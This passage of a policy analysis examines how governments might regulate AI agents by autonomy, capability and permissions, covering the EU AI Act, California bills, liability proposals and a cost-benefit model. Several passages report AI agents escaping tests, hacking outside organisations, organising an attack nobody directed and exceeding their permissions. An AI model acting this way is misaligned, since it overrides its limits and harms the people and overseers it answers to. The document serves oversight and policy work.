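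Interface would apply the same principle to AI agents on a five-level scale. Users would be mainly responsible for closely supervised agents with narrow tasks, while developers would bear more responsibility for agents that users can barely control. At the highest level, courts or lawmakers might consider strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A court would look at the user's control after harm had occurred, but the prospect of liability should affect the design earlier. For instance, a developer might require approval for payments to keep its agent at a lower level.

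This is compatible with the rule that "my agent did it" is no defence, because the proposal moves responsibility between people and companies and never gives it to the agent. The comparison with cars is weaker, because British law requires self-driving cars to be authorised before they use the road, which gives their users some assurance of safety. Agents have no equivalent, so Interface would still expect users to choose them carefully. Otherwise, a user could pick the most autonomous agent because someone else would pay for its mistakes. Britain also had no such cars on its roads when the brief came out in April 2025, so nobody knew how well the liability rules would work.

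Courts would need to place agents on the scale, and its levels combine user control with the breadth of an agent's tasks and its access to tools. The brief is also not quite consistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift to developers at that level, but a later passage leaves responsibility with users. Many workplace agents could be at level 3, so most disputes would probably arise there.

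Developers could also use approvals to shift blame to users rather than prevent harm. An agent that asks its user to confirm two hundred actions a day would look closely supervised, and its developer could argue that the user had control. A court should therefore ask whether a reasonable person could have reviewed those requests in the time available.

California's legislature has come closer to making duties depend on the autonomy a system exercises. In 2026 it passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would forbid employers to rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes this as the first such ban in any US state. An employer that relied *primarily* on an automated system would have to notify the worker and have a person corroborate the system's output. The bill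 still needed the governor's signature in mid-September.

Under this rule, two employers with the same software could have different duties because one has managers who investigate each case and the other doesn't. The distinction is sensible but hard to prove. If a manager reads a recommendation for ten seconds and agrees, the employer will say that a person corroborated it. The manager may believe so too, like the analysts in Anthropic's trial who saw the recommendation as mostly their own.

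### Counting three properties

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes tiers that rise with the number of these properties a system has: strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform tasks with many steps or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't trained for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks.

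| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No duty | No duty |
| 1 | One | No duty | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Register with the national authority | Authorities approve an assessment that puts a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | All three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that people can control the system |

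A fourth tier would prohibit any system that used more than 10^27 operations in training, or more than 10^20 operations per second when running, until countries agreed to lift the cap.

It is plausible to set a system's tier by counting how many of three properties it has (intelligence, generality and autonomy). People have time to check the answers of a very capable system that only answers questions, and an autonomous system with one narrow task has limited ways to cause trouble. A system with all three properties could pursue a wide range of plans without anyone checking them. The Future of Life Institute puts AlphaFold, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, in tier 1 because it is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous.

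Counting properties produces some odd results, however. The proposal lists MuZero, a program that learned several board and video games, as an example of both strong generality and intelligence. That would put it in tier 2 with OpenAI's o3, a model that could answer advanced science questions. A system just below the line on all three properties would be in tier 0, where no duties apply, even if its combination of abilities made it more dangerous than AlphaFold.

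Timing is also a difficulty, because the duty to register or seek approval begins before training, but the developer can't be sure which properties a model will have until afterwards. The developer would have to predict them, and might well base the prediction on the amount of computation planned for training.

Strong autonomy is defined by what a system *can* do without oversight, so on a literal reading, adding an approval button would not lower the system's tier. Recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, so a general agent built on one would probably reach tier 3. Nobody can yet produce the required proof for a large neural network, so the rule would be a ban in practice. The institute might accept that result, but a government should understand this effect before adopting the tiers.

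### Adjustable categories

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes continuously tracking authority (who makes the decisions), autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention) and accountability (how responsibility is divided among those involved). Regulators would build categories from these three quantities and adjust the boundaries as systems and circumstances changed. The paper compares this approach to body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight, with cut-offs of 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese".

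Engin and Hand's main example is an AI system for dispatching emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make the decisions and it is clear who is responsible. As the city comes to rely on it, the system acts in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. The system might keep its original label throughout. Engin and Hand want oversight to increase when such a system crosses certain thresholds, for example when people can no longer check every output and start checking samples, or when the system goes from giving advice to making decisions.

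Of these approaches, this one would detect exercised autonomy best, because it follows what happens after deployment, but it would also require far more information. Accountability, unlike height or weight, has no unit of measurement, so two regulators could observe the same city and disagree about how far accountability had moved.

A clear measurement can have more than one explanation. Suppose a hospital's doctors override 20 per cent of a system's recommendations in its first year and 2 per cent in its third. The system may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped thinking about its recommendations. A regulator would have good reason to investigate, perhaps through a simulated exercise that includes some recommendations known to be wrong. The fall alone is a weak reason to impose heavier duties automatically.

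Companies also need to know what the law requires before they spend money on a product. Engin and Hand acknowledge that categories that change too quickly would create uncertainty, and compare such categories to a statistical model that reacts to noise. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by monitoring continuously but moving the category boundaries only on fixed dates and with notice.

### The document summariser under each trigger

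The table covers the three changes to the summariser, each added to the one before. In this example, the company had clearly excluded recruitment until it added the ranking feature, recruiters approve every email and payment, and the program has users in both the EU and California. The original model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and is not expert-level. The stronger model comes from a large developer and took 3 × 10^26 operations. For proposals that are not law, the entries show what would happen if governments adopted them.

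| Trigger | Ranks applicants | Gains email and payment tools | Gets a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose (EU) | High-risk duties begin | Still high-risk; may need a new assessment | Still high-risk; may need a new assessment |
| Systemic risk (EU) | No new duty | No new duty | Duties fall on the model's developer |
| SB 53 | No new duty | No new duty | Duties fall on the model's developer |
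| Developers' own thresholds | No new duty | No new duty | Developer should have tested the model before release |
| SB 947 | No duty, as hiring is not discipline or dismissal | No duty | No duty |
| Autonomy certificate | Renewal if prompts or setting change | Renewal | Renewal |
| Interface's liability levels | Mainly the user | Mainly the user while approvals work | Mainly the user while approvals work |
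| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Tier 1 | Probably still tier 1 | Probably tier 3 |
| Engin and Hand's dimensions | More authority if recruiters follow the list | More to monitor | More autonomy if recruiters check less |

The EU law is the only one that gives the software company a new set of duties, and its purpose test does so at the first change. This is reasonable if the main worry is discrimination, because a biased list can harm applicants even if the program cannot send emails.

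The tools create different dangers, such as paying the wrong person or rejecting five hundred applicants by mistake. Under the AI Act, adding them could count as a "substantial modification", roughly a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance. The company would then have to reassess the system, but only because the program is already high-risk. If the company had added the same tools to a summariser used for market research, neither of the EU's two main triggers would have been met, although data protection and payment law would still apply.

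Using the stronger model affects the software company least under existing law and most under the Future of Life Institute's tiers. The model's developer took on systemic-risk and SB 53 duties when it trained and released the model, so those duties apply whether or not the summariser uses it. The institute's tiers would apply to the finished program, which could go from needing an audit to needing a mathematical proof, even though recruiters still approve everything the program sends.

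Suppose that a recruiter turns those approvals off. The program's EU class and the computation behind its model stay the same. But the employer might breach its duty to follow the provider's instructions on human oversight, and an autonomy certificate would no longer cover the program if the change raised it above the certified level. Under Interface's proposal, some of the liability could move from the employer to the developer. These effects all depend on a setting that the recruiter can change in seconds, and the only record may be in the employer's own logs.

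## When to regulate flexible systems that are not general

After choosing a trigger, a regulator still has to decide when to start applying it. The decision is hard for flexible but non-general systems, because a few of them could already do serious harm while most are ordinary office software. It also depends on where a system's limits come from, since some models can't do anything outside their field, while others could but run inside software that stops them.

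### Specialised models and confined agents

Biological design tools are specialised models that help scientists design proteins, DNA and even viruses. Their training limits them to one field. One example is Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners. It was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, and it can estimate whether a mutation is harmful or propose new stretches of DNA. Scientists have used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked. Evo 2 can do many jobs in biology, but changing its settings won't enable it to draft a contract.

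A confined agent contains a general model that its scaffold restricts to one job. For example, a bank could use a leading language model to answer questions on its help page, tell it to discuss only mortgages, and give it a single tool that looks up interest rates. The model would still be able to write software or plan a marketing campaign, but customers would see only answers about mortgages.

Getting Evo 2 to do a new kind of work requires further training, which takes data, computing power and skill. The bank could remove its mortgage agent's limits in an afternoon, and a customer might bypass them even sooner through persistent prompting. A regulator's test of Evo 2 should therefore stay valid until somebody retrains the model, whereas a test of the mortgage agent applies only to its current settings.

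Some systems fall between specialised and general. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper from the UK's Government Office for Science, notes that developers can build specialised systems quickly by starting from a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. Such a system may look specialised but keep much of the foundation model's breadth.

People can also combine a specialised tool with a general agent. Evo 2 takes no action on its designs, so a scientist has to choose one, order the DNA and do the laboratory work. A general agent with access to Evo 2 could take over the choosing and perhaps the ordering, without any change to Evo 2. A rule that applied only to biological design tools would not cover that agent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that speakers at a September 2025 meeting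 in the US Capitol expected biological danger to come from AI speeding up research in general, rather than from any single specialised tool.

### Are the leading models already general?

If the best models of late 2026 are already general, every agent built on one is a confined general system, and it is too late to regulate "before AGI". Researchers disagree about whether these models are general, partly because they use different standards.

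Even the ChatGPT of 2023 was an early form of AGI by Morris and colleagues' low standard, and models have improved a great deal since then. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their project's first trials, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the trials as models improve, so this finding applies only to current agents.

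Participants at the 2025 meeting in the Capitol described the leading systems as tools that still depended on human direction. That description is now outdated, because OpenAI's agents organised an attack the following summer that no person had directed. But an agent can act without direction and still be poor at many kinds of work, so the attack is better evidence of autonomy than of generality.

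The speakers also offered three different definitions of AGI. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a machine for deceiving governments and armies, and a third as a system that greatly speeds up AI research. A model could meet the first definition but not the third. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers also dispute the meaning of "intelligence" and "generality". Companies have another reason to disagree, because a reputation for being close to AGI attracts investors. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would probably lead to a long court case over whether AGI had arrived.

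### The EU's test of generality

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The model doesn't have to match people at any of them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose, because no list of tasks could cover every model. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. By the rule of thumb for training computation, a model with a billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

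The definition can exclude a narrow model that passes the test and include an unusually broad one that fails it. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

| Model | Training operations | Produces language? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Language model with few abilities | 10^22 | Yes | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can only transcribe |
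| Song generator | 10^24 | Yes, as lyrics | No, if it can only make music |
| Chess or video-game player | 10^24 | No | No, if it can only play games |
| Weather model | 10^24 | No | No, if it can only model weather |

Computation alone doesn't determine whether a system counts as general. The transcriber and the song generator both meet the computation threshold, but they are excluded because each does only one kind of job.

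None of the Commission's examples is a biological model. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, which took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about 20 times the threshold. But it generates DNA rather than language, so it resembles the weather model more than the chatbot and is probably not general-purpose. Someone could argue that it is one of the exceptions because it performs many distinct tasks within biology. Bengio and colleagues, who classify adaptable models of molecular structure as general-purpose, might agree.

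Whether a biological model counts as general-purpose matters because only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act. If the model is too narrow, its developer avoids the duties to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, however dangerous the model's designs are. Annex III doesn't list designing DNA as a high-risk use either. In the US, by contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

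Confined agents are easier to classify. The Act's definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, so the bank's restrictions don't turn a general model into a narrow one, and the model's developer keeps its duties. The bank would take on a developer's duties only if it changed the model substantially, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as using more than a third of the original training computation. If the original training took 3 × 10^24 operations, a company could use another 10^23, a thirtieth of that amount, to make the model an expert chemist without taking on those duties. That much training might be enough to add a dangerous skill.

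### The case for acting before AGI

*Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which is marked as not being government policy, argues that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, "not the breadth of tasks at which it can match human performance". An agent that only balances an electricity grid is very narrow, but its mistakes could leave a city without power. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is spreading through US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can put safeguards in place.

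Breadth still matters somewhat, because a broad system can cause harm in more ways and a regulator will find it harder to predict which. This is a reason to worry more about general systems, but it doesn't make the grid agent safe.

At the Capitol meeting, participants likewise expected dangers to build up as systems reason better and act more independently, with no clear starting point. The meeting's organisers recommend "no-regrets" steps that would be useful whether AGI came in 2 years or 30. These include teaching government staff to test advanced models, setting up ways for companies to report incidents, and planning for emergencies. About 80 people attended, and the Future of Life Institute, which wants strict rules for advanced AI, paid for the report. The participants' agreement is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general think. But the steps are cheap enough that a sceptic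 about AGI could support most of them.

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) looks for common ground between "presentists", who worry about present AI, and "futurists", who worry about human-level AI. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that both groups should consider the period between present and human-level AI important. Presentists care about problems they can foresee with some confidence, and many of those problems will continue into the medium term. Futurists care about the medium term because people will design human-level AI then, under whatever institutions exist by that time.

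Baum found only partial support for the hypothesis and acknowledged that the medium term could be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too mild for futurists. The flexible systems of 2026 make a better case for common ground than any he had in 2020, because they are dangerous now and have some of the abilities that worry futurists. They already exist, so by his definitions they have become near-term AI.

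Lawmaking is also slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's high-risk duties will begin to apply in December 2027, more than six years later. A government that starts drafting only after it has clear evidence of harm may not have a rule in force until the systems that caused the harm are obsolete.

### The case for waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma doesn't settle whether a government should act early or late, but Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply.

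The EU's AI Act shows how a law written early can miss what comes later. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, because it was built on the assumption that each system has a purpose and that regulators can list the dangerous purposes. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add a separate set of rules for models during negotiations. If the Act had passed in its first form, it would have missed a major development in AI. The revised version may also rely on the wrong feature, training computation. After a consultation in spring 2025, the Commission raised its computation threshold for general-purpose models because some of its reference models came from academic groups and non-profits that it didn't think the Act should cover.

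Early rules also do harm when they cover harmless tools. A small company with a document summariser may have to pay for the same kind of legal advice as a company with a dangerous agent. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Delaying such a technology leads to deaths it would have prevented, although the victims are hard to identify.

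Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the pace of progress in capability will. A new drug still has to pass clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. If they are right, regulators have more time than charts of model performance suggest. They still want to reform institutions and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they expect very capable models to be widely available whatever governments do.

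Their argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and ministries, which adopt new technology slowly. It is weaker for individuals, who can download a model and misuse it without an institution's approval. Slow adoption also gives little protection against agents that escape from a test, since they can do harm before anyone adopts them.

Collingridge's advice leaves some room for acting early. A duty to keep records is easy to repeal, and a threshold is easy to correct if the law lets a regulator adjust it. The AI Act, for example, allows the Commission to change the computation threshold for systemic risk without new legislation. A published model is much harder to correct, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

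### Four moments to act

During training, a developer can still decide what a model will be able to do. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, to make the model worse at designing them. A regulator could require this kind of precaution for biological models, because their developers know the field before training begins. It is less useful for a general model, because nobody knows at that stage what people will use it for. For general models, a regulator can more usefully require secure testing, since some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

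*At release*, testers can examine a finished model, and the developer can still withhold it. For a specialised model that anyone will be able to download, this is the last good opportunity to regulate. Evo 2's developers left some genomes out of its training data. Someone could try to restore the missing capability by training the published model on those genomes, and no regulator could stop every attempt. Release is a much less decisive stage for a confined agent, because most of the important choices come afterwards.

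A bank can increase the risk from its mortgage agent without releasing a new system, by letting the agent approve loans or by switching off human review. A duty that begins when permissions widen would apply only to companies that give their agents more freedom. The regulator would have to define which changes count, since companies adjust such settings constantly. A rule covering any new tool would produce thousands of reports a week. A rule covering any agent that starts to move money or make decisions about people without approval would be narrower and easier to check. It would still miss an agent whose supervisor stops reviewing its work, because the agent's permissions would not have changed.

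Waiting to regulate until *after an incident* gives the regulator the best evidence and spares companies whose products do no harm. This works well for small, visible and reversible harms, such as a shopping agent ordering the wrong shoes, but badly for an epidemic. It also depends on someone reporting the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the EU's independent expert panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported.

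A law can use more than one of these moments, and the EU's uses at least three.

### The EU's timetable

The EU began with general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by investigating developers, ordering corrections and imposing fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). It can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

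The rules for uses will take effect later than legislators first planned. Most high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the business news site Verdict reports that they will now begin on 2 December 2027. It reports that the duties for AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027, will now begin on 2 August 2028.

So the EU is regulating the capability of models before it regulates how they are used. This order works well if autonomy follows quickly from capability, because the Commission can examine a powerful model before companies build agents on it. It works poorly for specialised systems. For example, a recruitment tool built on a small model has no systemic-risk duties now and will have no high-risk duties until the end of 2027, though other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, already apply.

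The delay gives companies time to prepare and the Commission time to finish its guidance. But if the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, it will double more than four times in 16 months. The agents that companies use in December 2027 may be quite unlike those the delay was meant to help them prepare for.

### Does the AI Act cover testing?

In October 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, had found the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient. It had then sent formal requests for information, which are not findings that either company broke the law. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,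 2026) reports that one topic is whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. The Act's wording partly supports him, since it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

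Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison shows a weakness in the Commission's position, because biosafety rules apply to a laboratory before anything gets out. If the AI Act applies only after an escape, the Commission can punish poor containment but can't inspect it beforehand. The Act would then regulate at the fourth moment, after an incident, although its supporters describe it as preventive.

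But Scannell's reading may be too sweeping. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks from then on. These duties therefore seem to apply before release, like the duty to notify the Commission. However, the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

Companies also use unreleased models for real work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume that models they never release are exempt. The Commission already counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance if the work is essential to a service for customers. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, describes four ways the Act might cover internal use and finds the exception for scientific research especially complicated.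 Using an unreleased model to run customer support would be a fairly easy case for the Commission, but a pure test, such as the one OpenAI was running, is much harder.

A small share of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. If the model was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI couldn't argue that it wasn't yet on the market, though OpenAI could still argue that the activity was a test.

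### How the link between capability and autonomy changes the answer

Suppose companies stop requiring human approval for an agent's actions within weeks of getting a better model. A regulator that waited for them to do so would always act too late, since testing an agent properly might take longer than the company's decision. It should instead regulate based on capability, during training or at release, and treat a very capable model as though people will soon let it work alone.

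If companies can still choose how much autonomy to give their agents, and many require human approval for years because mistakes are expensive, duties on every capable model would mostly burden people who supervise their agents well. Regulators would do better to act when a company permits an agent to act without approval, because that permission distinguishes a bank whose agent drafts letters from one whose agent lends money.

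Both approaches assume that an agent stays within its permissions. If those limits often fail, an agent can become more autonomous without anybody choosing it. The regulator then needs to test whether the most capable models can get past their limits, and also supervise the companies that deliberately relax those limits.

For confined agents, the evidence best fits this last case. Users' approval settings vary widely, so permission matters, but the incidents of 2026 show that capable agents can exceed their permissions. The EU's expert panel has warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. If the panel is right, permission rules will become less reliable as models improve.

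A specialised model such as Evo 2 doesn't become more autonomous as it gets better at biology, so its capability is a poor guide to how independently it will act. The danger comes from what people or other agents do with its designs. Before such a model is released, a regulator should therefore judge it by the most harmful thing it can help someone make. The regulator should also reassess any general agent that gains access to it.

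### When the best choice flips: an illustration

All the numbers in this example are invented. A regulator is deciding what to do about agents that can make payments. Almost all of them currently wait for a person's approval. A new law would take three years, and *p* is the chance that many agents will start paying people by themselves before then. If they do, and no duties are in place, they will cause £400 million of harm that good testing and record-keeping would have prevented. The regulator has three options:

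- *Wait*, and start drafting a law only if problems appear.
- *Adopt a permission rule*, under which a company takes on duties when it lets an agent pay without approval. The scheme costs £10 million to run whatever happens. Companies spend £100 million on compliance, but only if agents gain this autonomy. The rule prevents 80 per cent of the harm. The rest comes from agents that get past their limits and from staff who approve payments without reading them.
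- *Impose early duties* on every agent capable of making payments alone, including those that people still supervise. Companies spend the £100 million immediately, and the duties prevent all of the harm.

Compared with waiting, the expected benefits in millions of pounds are:

permission rule = *p* × (320 − 100) − 10 = 220*p* − 10

early duties = 400*p* − 100

The table also includes a version of the permission rule that prevents only half of the harm, because the agents' limits are less reliable.

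| Chance that autonomy rises first | 2% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission rule, preventing 80% of the harm | −5.6 | 34 | 78 | 122 |
| Permission rule, preventing 50% of the harm | −8 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Early duties | −92 | −20 | 60 | 140 |

With fairly reliable limits, waiting is best if the chance is below about 4.5 per cent, the permission rule is best from there up to 50 per cent, and early duties are best above 50 per cent. With the less reliable limits, the permission rule is best only between 10 and 30 per cent. If the rule prevented less than 35 per cent of the harm, it would never be best.

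If the chance is 40 per cent, two regulators who agree about how fast autonomy will rise could still choose differently. A regulator who trusts the limits should adopt the permission rule, and one who doesn't should impose early duties.

A combination can do better than either measure alone. Suppose the limits are less reliable, and the regulator adds to the permission rule a £15 million test of whether the most capable agents can get past them. If the test leads companies to fix half of the remaining problems, it prevents another £100 million of harm. The two measures together then have an expected benefit of 200*p* − 25, in millions of pounds, and are the best choice when *p* is between 15 and 37.5 per cent.

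The speed of lawmaking also affects the choice. If autonomy has a 20 per cent chance of rising in any year, the chance that it rises within three years is about 49 per cent. If the government could pass a law in one year, the relevant chance would be only 20 per cent. With the less reliable limits, and the same costs and harm, that difference alone would make the permission rule the best of the three original options, instead of early duties. A government that gives its regulator power to adjust rules quickly can therefore impose fewer of them in advance.

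The size of the possible harm matters even more. If it were £40 billion, early duties would be better than the more reliable permission rule whenever the chance was above about 1.1 per cent. So a cautious regulator might test biological design tools before release but leave most shopping agents alone until something goes wrong.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and people who disagree about AI will put very different numbers into the formulas. They could narrow the disagreement with company records of how soon users turn off approvals after a new model comes out, and with repeated tests of how often agents get past their limits.
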